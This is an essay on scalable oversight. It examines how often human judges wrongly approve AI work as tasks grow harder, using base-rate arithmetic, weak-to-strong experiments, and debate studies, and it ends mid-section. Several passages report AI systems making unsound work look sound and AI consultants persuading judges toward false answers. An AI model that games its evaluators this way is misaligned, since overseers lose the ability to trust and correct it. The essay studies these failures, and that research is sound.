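# Whether human judgment errors remain rare as tasks exceed human competence

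## What does it mean to say that human judges are rarely misled?

Developers of large language models rely heavily on people to judge whether a model's answers, summaries or code are good, and they use large numbers of these judgments to adjust the model. This practice is a central part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Much reasoning about it assumes that the judges rarely make mistakes, so that a capable model can work out what the judges wanted and treat their mistakes as exceptions. Mistakes may not stay rare once the work is too hard for the judges, and whether they do depends partly on what "rare" means.

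### How a verdict becomes a training label

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, describes its steps. Developers collect conversations between people and an assistant model. The model writes several responses to each request, and human raters compare them and mark the ones they prefer. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences. Finally, the assistant writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards responses that score highly.

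Developers use a reward model because human time is scarce. After training on a limited set of comparisons, it can score any number of responses that no rater saw. Its score predicts which responses raters would prefer, and nothing in the procedure tests whether those responses are better. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* uses R for the signal that developers have (for instance, which answers fallible annotators judge correct) and R* for the signal they would like to have (which answers are correct). If raters err at random, the errors tend to average out over many comparisons. Systematic errors recur on recognisable kinds of cases, so they do not average out, and a reward model can learn them.

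Raters in RLHF usually compare responses, while a code reviewer approves or rejects a single piece of work. The difference matters little here, since picking the worse of two responses is the counterpart of approving a bad one. Not all labels come from people. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes training in which one model, the generator, learns from the feedback of another, the evaluator. Some of these schemes still begin with a phase of human feedback, so they depend on human judgment, though less directly. An automatic check can also replace the rater on some tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a fixed set of tests, so human verdicts matter most where no such check exists.

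### Judging and doing

People can often recognise a good solution that they could not have produced, and much of the hope for human oversight depends on this. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a companion post to the OpenAI paper, gives the small example of its own author, who would probably not have come up with the paper's approach but quickly saw that it was worth pursuing once Collin Burns proposed it. The post also estimates that in OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, raters could still judge models trained with roughly a hundred to a thousand times more pretraining compute than models that wrote about as well as the raters did.

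That is a large margin, but it comes from one pool of generalist workers and requests from users of one early product. It will also disappear if models keep improving. The same post allows that evaluation may be no easier than generation on some tasks.

In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh sorts the tasks people might want AI to do into those they can do themselves, those they can judge but not do, and those they can neither do nor judge accurately. He doubts that these categories simply rank tasks by difficulty. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be just as hard as AI safety research, and people may have got further with cryptography only because they have worked on it more. If so, difficulty alone will not predict where judges stop being reliable in a given field.

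*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success and answers that experts reliably agree on, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to specify how they know. The paper calls a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgment on it is systematically flawed. Its historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed to carry light. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 eventually forced physicists to give up the idea. Polling more physicists would not have corrected the error, because experts in the field shared it.

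### Looking good and being good

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a long program to reconcile its billing records. The reviewer could not have written the program and doesn't have time to read it all closely. She runs it on some examples, reads the parts that seem important, and approves or rejects it. The program is sound if it does what the company needs, whether or not she approves it. This gives four possible cases, since she can approve or reject a sound program and approve or reject an unsound one.

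| | It looks good, and she approves | It looks bad, and she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The program is sound** | It works, and her checks bear this out | It works by an unfamiliar method that she takes for a mistake |
| **The program is unsound** | It passes every check she tries, but loses refunds that cross the end of a year | It crashes on her first example |

She errs in two of the four cases. If she rejects a sound program, she wastes good work and steers the model away from a method it should have kept. The other error is a false approval, in which she approves an unsound program and rewards the model for work with a hidden flaw. False approvals are also hard to find afterwards because they look like every other approval in the training data. The flaw may go unnoticed until customers ask about their refunds.

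The same four cases arise with a long mathematical proof. If a computer can check every step, no reviewer has to judge whether the proof is valid, but someone still has to judge whether it proves the intended theorem. Programs leave more to judgment. Burns and colleagues imagine a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and they say people could no longer reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether the model answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run.

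There is already some testimony that cases in the lower left cell are becoming more common. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems are improving faster at making work seem good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. This is an impression from working with the systems and is not based on a count of false approvals.

### A small model in place of the human judge

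Such a count is hard to make. To measure how often judges err, an experimenter needs the correct answers, and for work beyond human competence these are mostly unavailable. Burns and colleagues got round the problem with an analogy, in which a small model plays the human judge and a large model plays the future system that outstrips its judges. This is weak-to-strong training, and it has three steps:

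1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label fresh examples. It gets some of them wrong. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included, and measure its accuracy against the correct answers.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best that one could expect from the student.

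The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with all correct labels.

A student might beat its supervisor because it already has most of the relevant ability from its earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks. An extra training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On the task closest to alignment practice, predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students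 usually recovered only about 10%.

Researchers still use PGR. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent seven days tuning existing methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days and reached 0.97. Their best method produced no statistically significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, so the 0.97 may reflect that pair of models more than weak supervision in general.

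A high PGR is also weak evidence about human judges, because it shows only that a student overcame one small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that the mistakes people make when they supervise superhuman systems may be of a different type. They add that future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which could make human mistakes easier to imitate than a small model's.

### Cows, camels and minority groups

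The idea that a learner can treat some cases as exceptions closely resembles one in older work on image recognition. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which someone trains a network to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, so the network can reach a low training error with a simple rule that labels green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

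The link between green and cow is a spurious correlation. It holds in most of the training pictures, but pasture is not what makes an animal a cow, so we should not expect the link to hold in the same way elsewhere. The pictures that break the link, such as cows on sand and camels on grass, form the minority group. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, reuse the example and define the minority group's share of the data as at most one half. Failures on a small minority barely lower average accuracy, which, as *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes, may be high while accuracy on some subgroup is unacceptably low.

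Language models show the same weakness on real data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for getting true-or-false judgments out of a model without human labels on the task itself. On a collection of political claims, most of the methods sorted the claims by political leaning because it was the more prominent feature, even though the prompt was plainly about truth.

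In human feedback, the reviewer's approval corresponds to the green background and the work's soundness to the cow. If she is usually right, approval and soundness mostly occur together, and her false approvals make up the minority group.

### Three things "rarely" can mean

The assumption at issue, then, is that people who judge AI outputs are wrong in only a small minority of cases. It has at least three readings, depending on which cases one counts:

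- few errors among all verdicts, approvals and rejections together (a low overall error rate);
- few unsound outputs among those the judge approves (a low wrong share of approvals);
- few approvals among the unsound outputs she sees (a low false-approval rate).

A reviewer can have a low overall error rate and still approve most of the unsound programs she sees, or be wrong in nearly half of her approvals, as two invented batches of 1,000 programs show. In the first batch, 900 programs are sound. The reviewer approves all of these and 60 of the 100 unsound ones. Only 6% of her verdicts and about 6% of her approvals are wrong, but she approves 60% of the unsound programs. In the second batch, the work is harder and only 100 programs are sound. She approves all of these and 90 of the 900 unsound ones. She now catches 90% of the unsound programs and is wrong in 9% of her verdicts, but 90 of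 her 190 approvals, or 47%, are wrong.

Which reading matters depends on how the judgments are used. A developer who trains a model to imitate approved work needs most approvals to be correct. A developer who relies on the reviewer as the last check before release needs her to catch unsound work, even if there is little of it. A reward model also learns from rejections, so the overall error rate matters too when training one. Each rate holds only for a stated set of cases. The reviewer who errs on 6% of all programs may be wrong about more than half of those that handle dates, which would put her in a majority-error regime on that set.

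*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, states the assumption most explicitly. It concerns debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. The post proposes as a candidate premise that the human's overall error rate is at most ε on questions drawn from a distribution μ, without anyone knowing which questions the human gets wrong. It presents this premise as something a safety argument would need, without claiming it is true, and stresses that the choice of μ matters a great deal. People might correctly answer nearly all the questions they normally meet and still be wrong on most of the strange ones that trained debaters put to them.

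Elsewhere the assumption is only implied, often by authors warning about it. Burns and colleagues observe that learning from human demonstrations and preferences assumes "high-quality human supervision", and so doubt that such methods will work for superhuman models. Anthropic likewise describes traditional machine learning as assuming access to a correct training signal, then lists systematic mistakes by human overseers among the ways this can fail. Ansh is closer to the hopeful view, suggesting in a footnote that the underlying structure of the data could be easier to learn than the labeller's biases, but he gives no figure for how many wrong labels would prevent this. In the experiment with Claude, Anthropic chose a small model that did better than random on the test tasks. This is a much weaker condition than rare error, and it describes the small model rather than human judges.

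Bowkis and colleagues reject the view that human approval indicates correctness on hard-to-supervise tasks. They do not estimate how often approval is mistaken, and "systematically flawed" does not imply a rate. A reviewer who always misjudges date handling, and nothing else, makes systematic errors, but how many she makes depends on how many of the programs she reviews handle dates.

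## How can wrong approvals become common as tasks get harder?

The share of a reviewer's approvals that are wrong depends partly on how well she judges and partly on how much of the work she reviews is unsound. If an AI system produces unsound work more often as its tasks get harder, a larger share of her approvals will be wrong even if she judges as well as before.

### Counting right and wrong approvals

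Let p be the base rate of sound outputs, meaning the share of all submitted outputs that are sound. Let t be the true-approval rate, the share of sound outputs that the reviewer approves, and let f be the false-approval rate, the same share for unsound outputs. Right approvals then make up pt of all outputs, because a sound output has to turn up and she has to approve it. False approvals make up (1 − p)f. The wrong share of approvals, W, is the false approvals divided by all the approvals:

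W = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + pt)

The overall error rate, e, adds the sound outputs she rejects to the unsound ones she approves:

e = p(1 − t) + (1 − p)f

Suppose the reviewer approves 90% of sound programs and 20% of unsound ones, however hard the work is. The results per 1,000 programs at four base rates are as follows.

| Base rate p | Right approvals | False approvals | Wrong share of approvals W | Overall error rate e |
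|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 720 | 40 | 5% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 450 | 100 | 18% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 180 | 160 | 47% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 180 | 67% | 19% |

In the bottom row, two thirds of her approvals are wrong, even though she is as good a judge as before, because there are fewer sound programs to approve and many more unsound ones that she might approve by mistake. Yet only 19% of her verdicts are wrong, because she correctly rejects 720 of the 900 unsound programs. A developer who tracked only the overall error rate would see it rise from 12% to 19% and might think that little had changed.

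Dividing false approvals by right ones makes the pattern easier to see:

W / (1 − W) = ((1 − p) / p) × (f / t)

The odds that an approval is wrong are the odds that any output is unsound, multiplied by f/t. For this reviewer f/t is 2/9, so her approval cuts the odds that a program is unsound by a factor of 4.5. But if unsound programs outnumber sound ones by nine to one, most of her approvals are still wrong. This happens whenever p is below f/(f + t), about 0.18.

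When the base rate p is low, lowering f reduces W much more than raising t does. With p at 0.1, a reviewer who approves 90% of sound programs and 20% of unsound ones has a W of 67%. Approving every sound program would lower W only to 64%, while approving just 2% of unsound programs would lower it to 17%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) makes a similar point about AI systems that check answers: when there are many candidates to choose from, a checker can miss some correct ones and still be useful, as long as its approvals are reliable.

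### When the judge gets worse too

Harder tasks probably also make the reviewer less accurate. If t falls or f rises until the two are equal, she is as likely to approve an unsound program as a sound one, and her verdict carries no information about which is which. W, the share of approved programs that are unsound, is then 1 − p, the same as the share among submitted programs.

A reviewer who flips a coin and one who approves everything unread are both in this position, but their overall error rates differ. The coin-flipper is wrong half the time, however much of the work is sound. The other is wrong only when the work is unsound, so at p = 0.95 her error rate is 5%. The careful reviewer from the table would have an error rate of about 11% on the same work, mostly from rejecting sound programs. A low overall error rate therefore doesn't show that a reviewer can tell good work from bad.

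A judge can also do worse than guessing. If correct programs tend to look strange and faulty ones familiar, she may approve unsound work more readily than sound work, so that f exceeds t. Experiments are needed to find out whether people reach this point on hard work, but arithmetically, most approvals can be wrong only if most outputs are unsound or the judge favours unsound outputs.

To prove this, suppose neither condition holds. Then at least half of the outputs are sound, so 1 − p ≤ p, and the judge does not favour unsound ones, so f ≤ t. Multiplying these inequalities gives (1 − p)f ≤ pt. Since W exceeds one half exactly when (1 − p)f > pt, at most half of her approvals are wrong. At least one condition must therefore hold for most approvals to be wrong, but one alone may not be enough. At p = 0.2, most of the programs are unsound, but 53% of the careful reviewer's approvals are still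 right.

The overall error rate behaves more simply on a balanced set, where half the outputs are sound. Setting p to one half gives

e = 1/2 + (f − t)/2

so more than half of her verdicts are wrong exactly when f exceeds t. This equivalence fails on other sets. With p at 0.1, a lenient reviewer who approves 90% of sound programs and 60% of unsound ones is wrong in 55% of her verdicts, although she still favours sound work. A harsh reviewer who approves 10% of sound programs and 30% of unsound ones does favour unsound work, but is wrong in only 36% of her verdicts. An error rate above one half is thus hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports the mix of cases, or reports t and f separately.

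### Two curves against difficulty

So far harder tasks have meant a lower p, but work that is hard for people need not be hard for an AI system. Most people couldn't check a twelve-digit multiplication in their heads, but they would almost never be wrong to accept a computer's answer. If a task is beyond human competence but well within the AI's, p stays high even though people can no longer judge the work.

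The soundness of the AI's work, p, and human discrimination, t − f, both start high on tasks that are easy for people. Discrimination is 1 for a perfect judge, zero for a judge who cannot tell sound work from unsound, and negative for one who favours unsound work. Much depends on whether p or t − f falls first as tasks get harder for people.

If reviewers lose the ability to tell good work from bad before the AI's work becomes less sound, nearly everything they approve is still sound at first. On harder tasks, where the AI's soundness falls too, nothing keeps unsound work out of the approvals. If soundness falls first, reviewers see a lot of bad work but can still recognise it, so their approvals stay reliable until sound work becomes scarce. Better AI systems produce sound work on harder tasks, but reviewers can judge harder tasks only if they get better training or tools.

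Three invented reviewers show what the combinations produce.

| Base rate p | Tells them apart (t = 0.9, f = 0.2) | Cannot tell (t = f = 0.7) | Favours unsound work (t = 0.6, f = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | W 1%, e 11% | W 5%, e 32% | W 7%, e 42% |
| 0.5 | W 18%, e 15% | W 50%, e 50% | W 57%, e 60% |
| 0.1 | W 67%, e 19% | W 90%, e 66% | W 92%, e 76% |

Wrong approvals are rare throughout the top row and outnumber right ones throughout the bottom row, so the quality of the reviewer matters most in between. The reviewer in the top right cell is worse than chance at telling sound work from unsound work, yet 93% of her approvals are right because there is so little unsound work to approve. She still approves 80% of the unsound work.

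A developer may be unable to tell from the reviewer's verdicts which row applies. The reviewer's approval rate is a = pt + (1 − p)f, which rearranges to p = (a − f)/(t − f). A reviewer who can tell the programs apart approves 76% of them when p is 0.8 and 27% when p is 0.1, so a fall in her approval rate warns the developer that p has dropped. A reviewer who cannot tell them apart approves 70% in every row, and the formula for p divides by zero because t equals f. The developer then needs other evidence about p, such as automatic tests or the results when customers use the program.

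Even in the top row, the reviewer may get worse at catching errors. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses such results as shifts in the searcher's criterion, the amount of evidence she needs before she reports a target. A reviewer who has seen months of good code could become lenient in the same way. This would barely raise W while p stayed high, but it would leave her badly prepared for a batch of harder tasks.

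### What is known about the two curves

Mathematics provides a clear case of low soundness. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematical research agent, on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's own checking component passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Human graders could classify 200 of these. They found that 137 were fundamentally flawed, 50 were valid arguments that answered a misreading of the problem, and 13 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. Of the 200 classified approvals, 68.5% were wrong if "sound" means technically correct, and 93.5% if it means answering the intended question. The judge here was an AI, but a human judge with the same t and f would have produced the same share of wrong approvals on these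 answers.

The soundness curve can move quickly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A base rate would also require a count of the failures. But with Lean as the judge, the false-approval rate for invalid proofs is practically zero, so nearly every accepted proof is valid even if most attempts fail. Lean does not help with misread problems like the 50 that Feng and colleagues found.

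Experiments on discrimination by AI judges show that t, the share of correct answers approved, and f, the share of wrong answers approved, can move separately. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As the problems got harder, t fell, while f showed no clear trend. But f was higher when a stronger model had written the answers, because stronger models' mistakes were harder to spot.

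A better AI system can therefore raise both p and f, which have opposite effects on W. In one of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, the two effects nearly cancelled. After GPT-4o filtered the answers of a smaller and a larger Gemma model, the accuracy gap between them shrank by about three quarters. On programming tasks, the higher base rate had the larger effect. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran more thorough tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's standard tests, and found that those from weaker models were wrong more often. This was true even though Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that unsound programs from stronger models are more likely to pass such tests.

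Some evidence from very hard mathematics is also encouraging. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions step by step, and the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had solved correctly. The two shares would be equal for a model that approved every step, so the result shows that the models could tell correct steps from incorrect ones to some extent, but it doesn't show how well.

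### The same arithmetic in medical screening

Doctors have long faced this problem with screening tests. A positive result corresponds to an approval, and a person with the disease corresponds to a sound output. The base rate p is then the prevalence of the disease, t is the test's sensitivity, f is its false-positive rate, and 1 − W is its positive predictive value.

A recent trial in England shows that errors can be rare among all of a test's results but common among its positive ones. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports on three annual rounds of a blood test called Galleri in people aged 50 and over. In the third round, doctors diagnosed cancer in 961 of 62,323 people (1.5%) within the follow-up period. The test was positive for 257 of those 961 and for 304 of the 61,362 others. Only 0.5% of people without a cancer diagnosis tested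 positive, and only 1.6% of all results were wrong, but 54% of the positive results were wrong.

In the first round, the figure had been 42%. The base rate explains little of the rise, because prevalence fell only from 1.6% to 1.5%, and people without cancer outnumbered those with it by a little over 60 to one in both rounds. The main change was that t/f fell from 85 to 54, probably because the first round picked up cancers that had gone undiagnosed for some time. Later rounds excluded the people diagnosed earlier, so the cancers left to find were newer or ones the test had already missed.

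The imbalance is greater in breast screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer, and *The screening value of mammography for breast cancer* gives digital mammography a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 4%. These figures imply that about 94% of positive mammograms are false alarms. Screening programmes can tolerate this because a positive result leads to further tests, which correct most of the mistakes. A false approval in a model's training data is usually not checked again.

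Medicine also offers a reason to doubt that t and f stay fixed as p falls. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a population whose average health varies while the threshold for disease stays the same. In that model, the false-positive rate falls as the disease becomes rarer, because more of the healthy people are far from the threshold. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, by contrast, treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes. If the average quality of AI work drops, many of the unsound outputs may similarly be obviously bad, and W would rise more slowly than in the table for the careful reviewer. However, f showed no clear trend in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that one should not count on this.

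### The same arithmetic in published research

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied this reasoning to science. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* traces his model largely to the framework for diagnostic tests. A statistically significant result corresponds to an approval. The chance that a study detects a real effect (its power) is t, and the chance that it reports an effect where there is none, usually set at 5%, is f. R is the ratio of real to unreal relationships among those that a field tests, or p/(1 − p). Ioannidis concludes that a finding is more likely true than false only if power times R exceeds that 5%, which is equivalent to pt > (1 − p)f.

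His most extreme example is a search through 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, the study finds six of the ten, along with about 5,000 false associations, so roughly one finding in 800 is true. When a large, well-run clinical trial tests a treatment with an even chance of working, a positive finding is true about 85% of the time. The statistical threshold is the same in both cases, and most of the difference comes from the base rate.

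Critics mostly dispute the numbers that go into the model. Goodman and Greenland (2007) accept that more claims are false than many people suspect, but call the proof partly circular because the model gives studies too little power to change anyone's mind. Ioannidis (2007) replied that credibility in his examples ranges from 0.1% to 85%. He added that, even without bias, a finding is probably more likely to be false than true in most research that is neither randomised nor large-scale.

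Later replications give a rough check, though in different fields. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes new tests of 274 positive claims from 164 papers. By the usual statistical standard, 55% of the claims and 49% of the papers held up. Failures were much less common than in the gene search, but they were not rare. The failure rate does not measure W directly, because a replication can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the original claim was true. Other definitions of success also put the share of papers that held up at 29% to 75%.

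Ioannidis also adds a term for bias, u, the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as findings anyway. Similarly, a persuasive presentation could lead the reviewer to approve a fraction u of both the sound and the unsound outputs she would otherwise have rejected. Her true-approval rate becomes t + u(1 − t) and her false-approval rate f + u(1 − f), which shrinks the gap between them to (1 − u)(t − f). With u at 0.3 and p at 0.2, the careful reviewer's W rises from 47% to 65%. Persuasion that works equally well on sound and unsound outputs can bring her close to guessing, but it cannot push f above t unless it works better on unsound outputs. Whether training on human approval has this effect is a separate question.

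### Trying again until something passes

When sound programs are rare, letting the AI try again after each rejection does not make the approved program for any one task more likely to be sound. Each attempt ends in a right approval with probability pt and in a false one with probability (1 − p)f, so the program that finally passes is unsound with probability W, however many attempts came before it. Iyengar calls the probability that it is sound, pt/(pt + (1 − p)f), the precision ceiling.

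When tasks vary in difficulty, retrying increases the share of approvals that are wrong. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with p at 0.8, and half are hard, with p at 0.1. If the AI makes one attempt at each task, 21% of the careful reviewer's approvals are wrong. If it keeps trying until every task has an approved program, 36% are wrong, because half of the approvals now come from hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues saw this pattern in models from 2024. As the models were allowed more attempts, the programs that passed were more often wrong. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, all four models they compared did best when stopped after five attempts or fewer.

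Showing the same program to several reviewers can help or hurt, depending on how many must approve it. Ioannidis notes that findings become less credible when many teams test the same question and a single positive result is enough to make the claim. Likewise, if three independent reviewers check a program and one approval is enough, W at p = 0.2 rises from 47% to 66%. If two reviewers must both approve it, W falls to about 16%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) similarly show in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that repeated confirmation makes a finding more likely to be true.

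The benefit of using several reviewers depends on their making different mistakes, and on hard tasks they may well make the same ones. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote among judges makes approvals less reliable whenever it increases the ratio of false approvals to right ones. This happened on the mathematics problems, but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

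## Do people judging hard work fall to guessing, or below it?

A judge who knows nothing about the subject and must choose between two answers that are equally likely to be right will be right half the time. Ignorance alone can't make her do worse. To be wrong on most such questions, she must repeatedly have some reason to prefer the wrong answer. Psychologists have found questions that have this effect on ordinary people. Measurements of people judging AI work are more mixed and depend heavily on which cases researchers count.

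### Questions that most people get wrong

Most people who are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. They know that Philadelphia is a large, famous city in Pennsylvania, and they reasonably associate such cities with capitals, so they get the answer wrong because of what they know, not because they are guessing.

People in this position are often confident. Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, gave volunteers two-choice general-knowledge questions and asked how sure they were of their answers. He reported in *Subjective confidence in one's answers* (2008) that people who chose the more popular answer were more confident than those who chose the other, even when the popular answer was wrong. Koriat argues that people draw on a shared stock of associations and feel sure when most of those that come to mind favour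 the same answer.

So trusting the most confident judge can backfire. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Koriat paired the answers of volunteers who had not talked to each other, and took the more confident answer from each pair. This was more accurate than individual judgment on questions that most people got right, but less accurate on questions that most people got wrong.

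Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a remedy that asks people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one chosen more often than people predicted. Suppose 65% of a group answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the group predicts on average that 75% will. "No" then has 35% of the votes against a predicted 25%, so the method picks "no". It works here because people who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others don't, while those who believe it is Philadelphia see little reason for anyone to disagree. Across several kinds of question, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

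The remedy therefore works only if a minority know the right answer and expect to be outvoted, and there may be no such minority when the work is beyond everyone's competence.

Without such a minority, adding judges makes things worse. Suppose that each of 11 judges is wrong about a certain question with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Their majority is wrong if at least six of them are, which has probability

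Σ (from k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k) ≈ 0.75

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick the k mistaken judges. A single judge is wrong 60% of the time, and the panel 75%. With 101 judges the figure is about 98%. The same arithmetic makes a large panel very reliable when each judge is right 60% of the time, so a panel amplifies whatever tendency its members share.

Real sets of tasks mix the two kinds of question. If each judge is wrong 60% of the time on the misleading half of the questions and 20% of the time on the other half, her average error rate is 40%. A panel of 11 is wrong on about 75% of the misleading questions and 1% of the others, for an average of 38%. The panel barely lowers the overall error rate, but nearly all the remaining errors fall on one recognisable kind of question. A developer who used the panel's verdicts as training labels would remove much of the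 random error but strengthen the systematic error.

### Judges who haven't seen the evidence

Experiments on debate begin with judges who know almost nothing about the subject. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people answer questions about science-fiction stories that they weren't allowed to read. In the debates, two people who had read the story argued for opposing answers and could reveal short quotations. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge talked to only one such person, who had an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Judges could stop whenever they liked, and each extra round carried a small penalty.

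The 19 participants, most of them student debaters at New York University, took turns as debaters and judges. Before hearing any arguments, judges nearly always gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. They were wrong 16% of the time after a debate and 26% after a consultancy. An answer counted as correct if earlier readers, who had unlimited time with the stories, had all chosen it.

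Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge in 40% of cases. This is the false-approval rate f, with the consultant's advice in place of the AI's output. It is high, but below half and far below the rate at which judges accepted honest advice. When GPT-4 was the consultant, f was only 13%, because the model was bad at arguing for false answers. Judges also rejected its honest advice 26% of the time, so they seem to have distrusted the model in general.

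Some of the remaining errors were systematic. Michael and colleagues tagged each mistake with one or more causes. In 29% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the dishonest side had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. But in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. More patience would probably help with these last two problems.

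In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with AI systems as the experts. Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong 40% of the time. The error rate fell to 22% with three rounds of a single AI consultant and to 12% with three rounds of debate. When language models were the judges, making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, while making the consultants more persuasive lowered it.

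These numbers are encouraging for debate, but the judges only lacked access to the text and could have understood it. Anyone who can read a short story can recognise a decisive quotation from it. Quoting the crucial line of a proof may not help a judge who doesn't understand the mathematics.

### Judges with a mistaken adviser

People also come to some questions with strong opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people online, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and had them judge whether claims about the disease were true. Experts had determined the correct answers by checking each claim against scientific papers. Participants gave a first verdict, went through three rounds with two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and gave a final verdict, all in about 11 minutes. Debate reduced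 the error rate from 37% to 30%, while consultancy left it at about 40%.

The consultancy average hides a much larger effect. In 230 of the 448 consultancy sessions, the AI argued for the false side. Rahman and colleagues split these sessions by whether the participant initially agreed with the AI. The results below pool the two groups.

| The consultant argued for | Sessions | Wrong before | Wrong after |
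|---|---|---|---|
| The true side | 218 | 38% | 16% |
| The false side | 230 | 39% | 63% |

When the adviser was wrong, accuracy fell below 50% among people who had previously been right more than half the time. In these sessions, participants with mainstream views got 71% of their final verdicts wrong, compared with 53% for the sceptics.

Even so, the participants did better than guessing at telling good advice from bad. They ended up agreeing with true advice 84% of the time (t) and with false advice 63% of the time (f), so their discrimination, t − f, was 0.21, down slightly from 0.23 before the conversation. The consultant drew people towards its side by nearly the same amount whether it was right or wrong, so their ability to tell the two apart came from what they already believed. On a subject where they had no useful beliefs, the same amount of persuasion would have left them guessing,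 with f about equal to t.

GPT-4o was the consultant here. It was told to argue for its side but was not trained on these judges' verdicts. A model trained on human approval might become more persuasive, which is one reason to ask how such training affects f.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

In these consultancy experiments, the adviser is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agrees gets half the questions wrong. Real AI systems are right more often, and people know this. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), an earlier study of this more realistic situation, seemed encouraging because it found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone.

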